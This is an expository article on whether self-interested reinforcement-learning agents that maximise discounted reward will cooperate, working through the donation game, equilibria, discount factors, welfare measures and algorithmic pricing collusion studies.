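# Whether self-interested agents that maximise discounted reward will cooperate

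## Agents, rewards and the argument that self-interest is enough

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, or agent, acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Researchers usually assume that each agent seeks only its own reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares this to the assumption of rationality in classical economics. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes trained agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the rational, self-interested person of economic theory.

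Since 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, game theorists have studied whether self-interested people will cooperate. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* that people increasingly delegate decisions to artificial agents, which then face the same problem in social and economic systems.

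### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) counts everything outside the agent as its environment, including other agents. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each available action in each situation. The situation may include a memory of earlier events, so "cooperate unless the other player has ever defected" is a policy. The reward is a single number that the agent receives from the environment at each step.

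In a Markov game, several agents act in one environment. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. At every step all the agents choose their actions at once, and the rewards and probabilities depend on the current state and their joint action. Markov games are also called stochastic games, the name Lloyd Shapley used when he studied them in 1953.

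Leibo and colleagues built a simple game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a small world and earn reward by collecting apples. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other, though firing earns no reward in itself. The state is roughly the position of the agents and the apples, and the actions are the moves and the beam. The agents learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and to fire more often as apples grew scarce, although their objective stayed the same.

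*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways in which agents' rewards can be related. If all agents receive the same reward, an agent that pursues its own return also pursues the group's, and the remaining problem is coordination. If the rewards always sum to zero, agents can gain only at one another's expense. The question of whether self-interested agents will cooperate arises in mixed-motive games, where the agents' rewards differ and partly conflict. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) places every market and every system whose agents have separate owners in this class.

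An agent rarely wants only the next reward, so the theory needs a way to add up rewards over time. The standard choice is the expected discounted return. In close to the notation of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), the return of agent i is

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running over 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the joint action of all n agents, rᵢ is agent i's reward function, and π₁ to πₙ are the agents' policies. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ. E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices. An agent that receives a reward of 2 at every step forever has a return of 2/(1 − γ), which is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 20 when γ is 0.9.

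The left side of the formula includes every agent's policy, although agent i controls only πᵢ. Its return therefore also depends on the other agents' choices, which is the only difference from single-agent learning.

Designers sometimes add terms to an agent's reward, or redistribute rewards among agents, to change what the agents learn. "Game reward" means the reward that the environment gives before any such changes. A self-interested agent aims only to maximise its own expected discounted return in game reward.

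### The donation game

The donation game models the conflict between private and joint interest. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the player's own reward by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither reward. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls this game the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. With b = 3 and c = 1, players A and B receive the following rewards.

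| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Suppose the players meet once and choose at the same time. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call such an action strictly dominant. B is in the same position, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. A game with this conflict is a social dilemma.

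A short calculation gives the same result. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected reward is 3q − p. The first term is what A expects to gain from B's cooperation, which A cannot influence in a single meeting. The second is what A expects to lose by cooperating. Whatever q is, A does best with p = 0.

This separation into what a player receives and what it gives up is specific to the donation game, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) describes as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. In the version of the dilemma that Garrido-Merchán uses, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector, whereas in the donation game the gain is always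 c.

The simple structure also makes results easy to interpret. Each act of cooperation adds b − c = 2 to the pair's total reward, regardless of who cooperates or what the other agent does. Dividing the average reward per agent per round by its maximum of 2 therefore gives the pair's rate of cooperation. For example, if the agents average 1 each, they cooperated half the time.

### Best responses and equilibria

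A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. In the single donation game, defecting is A's best response whatever B does, but in most games the best response depends on the other agents' policies.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Garrido-Merchán restates this in terms of the single-agent learning problem that each agent faces when all the other agents' policies are fixed. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is already a best solution to its own problem. In the single donation game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because under mutual cooperation either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

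The definition of an equilibrium doesn't require it to be good or unique. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other football. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, with a reward of 2 for the player who prefers it and 1 for the other. Both going to the football is another, with the rewards reversed. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking their preferred event with probability 2/3. They then end up at different events five times in nine and average only 2/3 each. We therefore can't tell from a report that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game whether a given player earned 2, 1 or an average of 2/3.

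A further problem in games with more than one step is that a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose that in the donation game, ignoring discounting, B has an extra move at the end in which it can give up 1 of its own reward to destroy 4 of A's. B's policy is to defect, and to use the extra move only if A defected. A's best response is to cooperate and get −1, since defecting would get it −4. B then gets 3, the most the game offers. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A did defect, a self-interested B would not use the extra move, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing.

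Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium, proposed in 1965, excludes such cases. It requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows those policies. In the example, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is mutual defection, with the extra move unused. This requirement matters because policies that sustain cooperation usually include a threat to punish defection, and a threat that an agent would rather not carry out gives others little reason to cooperate.

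### How agents learn from reward

An equilibrium describes the behaviour agents might settle into, but not how they get there. Reinforcement learning provides ways for agents to change their behaviour, mostly through two families of methods that Du and colleagues review.

Q-learning keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. The value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

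Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket contains the reward r the agent received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards this newer one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but now and then it tries one at random in case it is better. If an agent plays single donation games, with nothing carried over from one to the next, against a partner that cooperates half the time, its estimates move towards 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, and it learns to defect.

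Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, which are typically the weights of a neural network. They estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the expected return. The agent acts, observes the returns, and makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. In the single donation game, A's expected return is 3q − p, which falls by as much as p, A's probability of cooperating, rises, so the updates push p down. Actor–critic methods combine a policy that chooses actions with a value estimate that guides the policy's updates.

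Both families were designed for a single agent in an environment whose rules don't change. When several agents learn at once, each one changes the problem the others are solving as it improves.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for relying on self-interest takes four premises.

1. Each agent maximises its own expected discounted return.
2. An outcome that is cooperative among the agents is good overall.
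3. If agents meet again and are patient enough, cooperation is an equilibrium.
4. Agents that learn from reward reach that equilibrium.

Therefore self-interest is enough. A designer who wants a good collective outcome can give each agent its own game reward, let it learn, and add nothing else. An agent is "patient" if its discount factor is close enough to 1. The conclusion depends on the conditions in the third premise, so it applies to agents that will keep interacting and that give weight to future rewards.

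Geng and colleagues defend a careful version of premises 3 and 4 together. They conclude from a mathematical analysis, which they checked in simulations, that reinforcement learning can steer self-interested agents to cooperate when the agents value the future over immediate temptation. Silver and colleagues defend a broader thesis that is easily confused with the argument. They hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence, because an agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually receive more reward. But by social intelligence they mean skill in dealing with other agents, such as a squirrel's ability to bluff about where it has hidden its nuts, and the hypothesis does not imply that a skilled agent will cooperate.

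Premise 1 connects the theory to the agents, because best responses and equilibria are defined in terms of returns. The premise would be false of an agent that had learned to pursue something else, such as the group's total reward, or to follow a habit that earns it less than it could get.

In the donation game, cooperation among the agents seems good overall because mutual cooperation raises the total from 0 to 4 and nobody else is involved. But cooperation isn't good overall in every game. Two pricing programs, for example, could cooperate by keeping prices high, at the expense of customers who are not players in the game.

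Premise 3 is a mathematical claim that one can check game by game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues note in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet once, but that cooperative equilibria also exist when they meet indefinitely. The premise would fail for a pair of agents whose future together is so short, or so heavily discounted, that each does better by defecting, whatever the other threatens to do later.

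The argument must still show that learning finds a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and premise 4 fails whenever learners settle on it even though a cooperative equilibrium was available.

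## What self-interest and discounting mean

According to premise 1, each agent maximises its own expected discounted return. This combines three assumptions: the agent pursues its own reward, it does so as well as possible, and it gives later rewards less weight. An agent can satisfy one without the others.

### Self-interested, selfish and rational

Game theorists often use "self-interested" in a weak sense. In *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, part of their game theory course, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that a self-interested agent need not wish others harm or care only about itself. It only needs to have its own preferences about states of the world and act on them. A person who wants only to relieve famine is self-interested in this sense. Premise 1 requires a narrower sense, in which the agent's objective contains only its own game reward.

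Self-interest concerns what an agent's objective contains, while rationality concerns how well the agent pursues it. Jackson and colleagues define rationality as acting to maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent likes each outcome. Suppose agent A in the donation game wants to maximise the pair's total reward. Each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total, so a rational A always cooperates, but it isn't self-interested. An agent can also be self-interested without being rational. Geng and colleagues found that self-interested Q-learners with optimistic initial estimates can mistakenly settle into cooperating most of the time in single donation games, because they explore too little to correct those estimates.

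In ordinary speech, selfishness means disregarding other people, but a self-interested agent may treat others well because it benefits from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) sets out an old version of this argument. Everyone needs other people's cooperation to get goods such as defence and friendship, so an egoist does best by acting as if other people's interests mattered, provided they do the same. But this argument gives an egoist no reason to help anyone who can neither return the favour nor retaliate, or to make a sacrifice so large that no later gain could make up for it, such as giving up one's life.

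A self-interested agent may also serve someone else's interests. Rasmusson and Janson expect software agents that bargain in open markets to be self-interested because they work for particular clients. They say a personal travel agent program should protect its client's interests, not the airlines' profits. Its reward in the game then represents what the client wants. Even if the client were a charity, the program would be self-interested as long as it ignored the other programs' rewards.

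### How to keep the claim from being empty

Psychological egoism is the theory that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others looks like a counterexample. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a defender could reply that the soldier did what he most wanted, and so pursued his own interest. But if satisfying any preference counts as self-interest, every intentional act is self-interested and no observation could refute the theory. The soldier would also count as no less selfish than one who pushes someone else onto the grenade to save himself.

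The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that one can encode any behaviour as reward maximisation by choosing the reward to fit. For example, an agent that always cooperates in the donation game maximises its own reward if "reward" is defined as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Swapping those values makes the same true of an agent that always defects. If "reward" may include anything, such as the welfare of others, premise 1 is true of every agent.

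The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about economic theory in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists let a single preference ordering stand for a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what ought to be done and their actual choices. He called the result "definitional egoism", which requires only that a person's choices be consistent. Some economists, such as Gary Becker, later broadened what counts as self-interest. Sen replied in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) that a person can have good reason to pursue objectives outside their own interest, however broadly it is defined.

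Distinguishing game reward from shaped reward removes the problem. The rules of the game fix the game reward before anyone observes what the agent does, so the claim that an agent maximises its own game reward could turn out to be false. In the donation game, if a designer trains agent A on the pair's total, cooperating raises A's shaped reward by 2 but still lowers its game reward by 1. A's cooperation is then no evidence that self-interest is enough for cooperation, because the designer has given A a different objective. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) similarly separates the reward an agent earns in an episode (one complete run of a game) from the reward it has after the agents pass shares to one another. Without such transfers, each agent is self-interested.

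A designer might shape an agent's reward because the change will earn the agent more game reward in the end. Silver and colleagues allow for this when they note that an agent's internal reward can differ from the design goal it serves. But an agent that pursues a shaped reward is not self-interested. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may have learned to care about duty because doing their duty used to benefit them, but that the origin of a desire doesn't determine what it is a desire for.

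If the rewards are fixed in advance, a researcher can test for self-interest by removing what an agent gains from helping and seeing whether it still helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments of this kind that the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues ran on people. Participants who felt strong empathy for someone in need helped no less when they could easily escape the unpleasant experience or believed their behaviour would stay secret. They may not have expected leaving to end their distress, but the results are still hard to reconcile with psychological egoism. The equivalent test for a trained agent is a single donation game with a partner it will never meet again. A competent self-interested agent will defect if it knows they will not meet again.

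Premise 1 correctly describes the training objective of an agent trained on its own game reward, but it may be false of the trained agent. It is more doubtful for language models, which first learn from human writing.

### Three readings of the discount factor

The discounted return multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. This weight can represent a preference, a probability or a technical choice. The calculation is the same in each case, but what one can conclude about the agent depends on which of these the weight represents.

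Geng and colleagues describe γ as a preference, a measure of how much the agent cares about the future compared with the present. A reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99. Self-interest doesn't require such a preference. A rational egoist, who holds that one ought always to do what is best for oneself, treats the timing of a good as irrelevant in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who doesn't want a good pension yet but will want one later. If paying in now would make their life go best overall, the rational egoist says they should pay. An agent with a low γ might refuse and end up with less total reward, so discounting can lead an agent to act against its own later interests.

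γ can also be the probability that the interaction continues. Suppose an agent values early and late rewards equally, but after each step the game continues with probability γ and otherwise ends for good. The agent receives the reward at step t only if the game has continued t times in a row, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward is therefore exactly the discounted return. With γ = 0.9, the game lasts ten steps on average. If the agent also prefers the present, the two factors multiply: a preference of 0.99 and a continuation probability of 0.95 have the same effect as a γ of about 0.94. On this reading a designer can raise γ by making the agents more likely to meet again, without changing what they want. The equivalence assumes that the agents' actions don't affect whether the game continues. Game theorists usually write the discount factor as δ, which Garrido-Merchán calls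 the most frequent source of confusion for people who read both literatures.

But researchers often use γ as a technical device. Without discounting, an agent that gets 2 at every step forever has the same infinite return as one that gets 1, so they can't be ranked by return. If γ is below 1 and no reward is larger than R, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ). Discounting also makes Q-learning more stable. The update rule multiplies the estimated value of the next state by γ, so an error of size d in that estimate contributes an error of at most γd to the new one. If the other agents' policies stay fixed and the agent repeatedly recalculates its whole table exactly, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing that error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but can take 230 at γ = 0.99. Designers therefore have a practical reason to choose a lower γ, regardless of anyone's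 preferences. Reward maximisation doesn't require discounting. Silver and colleagues list discounted reward as one option, alongside the sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps and the average reward per step.

On any of these readings, 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how far ahead the agent looks. This "effective horizon" is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and comes to 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and one that arrives at the horizon has a little over a third of its full weight.

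### A harvester with no rivals

Discounting can lead to a poor outcome even with only one agent. Suppose a lone harvester can take 1 now or 2 after k steps. The delayed harvest is worth 2γᵏ now, so the harvester waits if

2γᵏ > 1, which means k < ln 2 / (−ln γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent will wait at most 6 steps for a reward of 2 rather than take a reward of 1 now, because 2 × 0.9⁶ is about 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96. With γ = 0.99, it will wait at most 68 steps.

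The same reasoning can lead a harvester to destroy a renewable resource. Suppose a pond holds 20 fish, and the harvester can either catch all of them now or catch 1 at every step forever, starting now, while the remaining fish replace what it takes. The steady catch has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A harvester with γ = 0.9 therefore empties the pond for a return of 20, while one with γ = 0.99 preserves it. The two choices are equally good at γ = 0.95, where the effective horizon is 20 steps.

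There was only one agent, so conflict between agents did not cause the loss. When several agents exhaust a shared resource, the cause could be conflict, impatience or both. Researchers can check by putting a single agent with the same γ in the same environment. If it also exhausts the resource, impatience is enough to explain the result. In the pond example, making several harvesters share their rewards wouldn't help, because a team that maximised its joint return with γ = 0.9 would also take all the fish at once.

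Reported results can hide this cause because researchers often train agents on the discounted return but report the undiscounted episode reward, the sum of rewards over one run. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a harvester that empties the pond scores 20 and one that preserves it scores 1,000. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the first agent had learned badly, although at γ = 0.9 it did what its training objective required. Similarly, if a new training method raises the group's episode reward in a social dilemma, the agents may have become better at cooperating or merely more patient. Researchers can separate these explanations by also reporting γ and the discounted return, and by repeating the experiment with several values of γ.

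### "Reward is enough" and its critics

The broadest case for relying on reward maximisation to produce cooperation starts from Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They consider one agent that maximises its reward in an environment containing other agents, whereas game theorists often formalise social intelligence as finding an equilibrium. The agent learns to anticipate and influence the others because doing so increases its reward. The other agents may change their behaviour in response to what it does, but so may other parts of the environment, such as, in their example, a jammed door that opens only after a certain number of attempts.

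One can extend this argument to cooperation. If other agents return favours and punish defection, helping them is a way to earn reward, and a capable learner should discover this. Silver and colleagues' examples include a kitchen robot that encourages children to make less mess, and an agent that builds long-term relationships to help it negotiate for food. A designer would then need only a good learner and an environment that rewards cooperation, without a separate theory of cooperation.

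But the extended argument supports cooperation only with agents that make it more rewarding than defection, for example by retaliating. Silver and colleagues point out that a reward maximiser can do better than an equilibrium by exploiting others' suboptimal behaviour. In a repeated donation game against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, the same reasoning favours defecting every time, which earns 3 per round instead of 2.

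Treating other agents as part of the environment creates a further difficulty. Silver and colleagues say reward maximisation has the advantage of a unique optimal value, which games such as the battle of the sexes lack. According to Garrido-Merchán, treating other agents as environment is exact when their policies are frozen and incorrect when every agent is learning at once. The textbook chapter *Multiagent Systems* also advises against it, because strategic agents should be open to coordination and perhaps negotiation with one another. The jammed door example answers part of this criticism, because an agent with enough memory could learn how a partner adapts to it. But if the partner is doing the same, the best value each can reach depends on what the other learns.

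Several published replies challenge the hypothesis itself. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. A weighted sum of several goals can't represent every way of trading them off, such as a strict priority for safety over any gain in speed. They therefore propose giving agents a separate reward for each goal. They also describe programs that trade locally generated electricity for households. These should keep costs down, but they should not manipulate the market or submit bluff bids, even if this would maximise their reward.

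The electricity example is a good objection to relying on self-interest, because a more capable trader could be better at manipulating the market. But separate rewards don't remove the conflict of interest. In the donation game, an agent with several goals still loses by cooperating if every goal depends only on the agent's own game reward. It has a reason to cooperate if one of its goals is the other player's welfare, but it is no longer self-interested.

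TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses Silver and colleagues' hypothesis as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. But the hypothesis does make a falsifiable claim, that intelligent abilities will arise from simple rewards that nobody chose in order to produce them. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go although its reward depended only on winning or losing. The corresponding claim about cooperation is that agents will learn to cooperate from game reward alone. AlphaZero's success is no evidence for that, because Go is zero-sum and its players have nothing to gain by cooperating.

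Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation can't explain social intelligence, among other abilities. He traces the idea that it can to *homo economicus* and says that this idea overlaps with radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour through reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their approach from behaviourism, because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. An idea's origins don't show that it is false, but the comparison with *homo economicus* matters if one uses the hypothesis to explain human cooperation, because Batson's experiments and Sen's criticism count against the assumption that people pursue only their own interests.

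*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) attributes cooperation partly to the agent's environment. It argues that a generally intelligent agent must be able to reason about auctions, contracts, regulations and other incentive structures, and must itself operate within structures that align individual behaviour with collective benefit. Without such structures, skill alone may not be enough for cooperation. For example, in a single donation game with no contract and no prospect of meeting again, an agent that gets better at maximising its own reward just defects more reliably.

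## What counts as a cooperative outcome

According to premise 2, a cooperative outcome among the agents is good overall. To test this, we need a way to compare outcomes for a group, a definition of cooperation that also works in long games, and a decision about whose gains and losses count.

### Three measures of welfare

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the donation game, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, because both players' payoffs rise from 0 to 2. If only A switches to cooperating, B's payoff rises to 3 but A's falls to −1, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. Most changes help some agents and hurt others, so this test leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked.

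A welfare measure ranks every outcome by turning the agents' returns into a single number. Researchers most often use the sum of the returns, also called utilitarian welfare. Two alternatives are the return of the worst-off agent and the product of the returns, known as Nash welfare. Suppose two agents can reach three outcomes:

| Outcome | A's return | B's return | Sum | Worst-off agent | Product |
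|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 | **13** | 1 | 12 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | **32** |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |

Each measure picks a different outcome, and no move between the three is a Pareto improvement.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that maximising the sum can demand extreme sacrifices. For example, it could require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. They prefer proportional fairness, a standard that engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunications networks, and they train agents to pursue it. An outcome x* is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible outcome x, the agents' proportional gains and losses add up to zero or less:

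Σᵢ (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x*)) / uᵢ(x*) ≤ 0

Here uᵢ is agent i's return. Outcome Y passes this test because the proportional changes add up to less than zero for a move to either X or Z. A move from Y to X raises A's return by 50% and lowers B's by 75%, a total of -25%. A move from Y to Z lowers A's return by 37.5% and raises B's by 25%, a total of -12.5%. A proportionally fair outcome also has the highest product of returns. If the proportional changes add up to zero or less, the ratios of new to old returns average at most 1. The geometric mean of these ratios is never larger than their average, so the product of returns can't rise.

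Different choices about how to measure reward can change the rankings by sum and by product. Doubling all of B's returns doubles every product, so the ranking by product stays the same, but Y then has the highest sum. Adding 100 to every return doesn't change the ranking by sum, but X then has the highest product. The product also requires positive returns, so it can't be applied directly to the donation game, where a lone cooperator gets −1.

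In the donation game, mutual cooperation is best by the sum and for the worst-off player, and also by the product if we add a constant to make all the rewards positive. The measures disagree only about whether lone cooperation is better than mutual defection. Lone cooperation has a higher sum (2 against 0) but leaves the worst-off player with −1 instead of 0. In larger games the disagreement can matter more. *Clean Up*, one of the games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, has seven agents who earn reward only by picking apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. The sum of returns could be high even if one agent only cleaned and so earned nothing.

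### Greed, fear and the stag hunt

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define a social dilemma for two players with two actions by means of four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets if both cooperate and P the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if:

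- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being a lone cooperator
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed is a reason to defect against a cooperator, and fear is a reason to defect against a defector. Both reasons apply in the donation game, because T = 3 is greater than R = 2 and P = 0 is greater than S = −1.

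In the stag hunt, a player's only reason to defect is fear that the other will. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can defect by hunting hares instead. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the best response to a partner who does the same, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even when the game is played only once. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

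Suppose a hunter believes the other will hunt the stag with probability q. Hunting the stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hares is worth 3q + (1 − q), so the stag is better if q is above 1/2. In a single donation game, no belief about the other player would make cooperation worthwhile. The stag hunt is therefore a coordination problem, in which self-interested agents would cooperate if each were confident enough that the other would, without a different objective or a threat of punishment.

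In longer games, no single action amounts to cooperating, so cooperation is a property of whole policies. Leibo and colleagues classified policies by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent in Gathering fires its beam. Policies below one threshold counted as cooperative, those above a higher threshold as defecting, and those in between as neither. They then played policies of the two kinds against each other and used the average returns as R, P, S and T. Both Gathering and Wolfpack, a hunting game, had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. But some changes to the environment that promoted cooperation in one game discouraged it in the other, so the four payoffs alone don't determine what agents will learn.

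*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends the definition to Markov games with any number of players. A game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones is a social dilemma if:

1. the sum of returns is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do
2. for each agent, there is some combination of the others' policies against which it does better by defecting
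3. every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

For two players in symmetric positions, these conditions are Leibo and colleagues' inequalities plus T + S > 2P, which requires a lone cooperator to raise the total payoff above that of mutual defection. The donation game meets this added requirement (2 > 0), and so does the stag hunt above (3 > 2). But if a hare were always worth 3, a lone stag hunter would lower the total from 6 to 3, and the stag hunt would no longer qualify. Both definitions can therefore include coordination problems such as the stag hunt above, so calling a game a social dilemma doesn't show that self-interest prevents cooperation in it.

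### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy and the price of stability measure how much welfare is lost when agents pursue their own rewards. Garrido-Merchán defines the price of anarchy as the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. If the game is about costs, both ratios are inverted, so that 1 is always the ideal.

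The standard example is a road network described by the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow one that takes x hours if a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and the journey lasts an hour. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two times, 4/3. Garrido-Merchán advises practitioners to calculate this ratio before blaming a learning algorithm, because self-interested agents produce a loss of that size even when they learn perfectly.

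Comparing the two ratios helps separate coordination problems from harder conflicts. In the stag hunt, the best total is 8, and the equilibria in which agents don't randomise have totals of 8 and 2. The price of anarchy is 4 but the price of stability is 1, so agents could reach the best total by settling on the better equilibrium. In a donation game played once, the two ratios are equal because there is only one equilibrium.

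A serious weakness of this ratio is that it changes when we add a constant to every payoff, even though no player's decision changes. In the donation game, the best total is 4 and the equilibrium total is 0, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. If we add 1 to every payoff, the totals become 6 and 2 and the ratio falls to 3. If we add 10 instead, it falls to 1.2. In each case, a player still gains exactly 1 by defecting. The ratio is informative when zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for travel time, but rewards in a learning environment often have an arbitrary zero.

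One way to measure cooperation is to divide the agents' welfare gain over the equilibrium by the gap between equilibrium welfare and the best possible welfare. Adding a constant to every payoff or changing the units doesn't affect this fraction. Studies of pricing algorithms use a similar scale, on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

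All these measures can include only the players, whose cooperation may harm others. Suppose the two players in the donation game are sellers, and cooperating means keeping the price high. A seller that does so loses 1, while its rival gains 3 from the customers who switch. If both keep prices high, each gains 2. But if buyers pay 4 more for what they still buy and lose 1 of value from purchases they no longer make, they lose 5 in all, and total welfare falls by 1.

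The sellers' rewards are the same as before, so the game still meets every condition for a social dilemma, and mutual cooperation is still a Pareto improvement for the players. But it is not a Pareto improvement for everyone, because outsiders lose, and they lose more than the players gain. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim. One could restrict it to games in which outsiders lose less than the players gain, but then a designer has to check the effect on outsiders in each case, which the agents' rewards don't measure.

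*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on whether learning agents cooperate in this harmful way. In its baseline setting, two Q-learning agents act as sellers in a simulated market, each with a production cost of 1, and repeatedly choose among 15 prices. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93. Each agent has a discount factor of 0.95 and a table with an entry for every combination of the two sellers' previous prices. The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate.

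Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this as a learned strategy of punishing a price cut and then forgiving it.

### Whether high prices require punishment

If that interpretation is right, the agents learned a threat that makes defection unprofitable, which is the kind of policy premise 3 relies on. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested the interpretation by training 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switching learning off. Prices averaged 0.67 on the scale from competitive to monopoly. The original response to a price cut also appeared. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their previous pattern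 of prices in 1,006.

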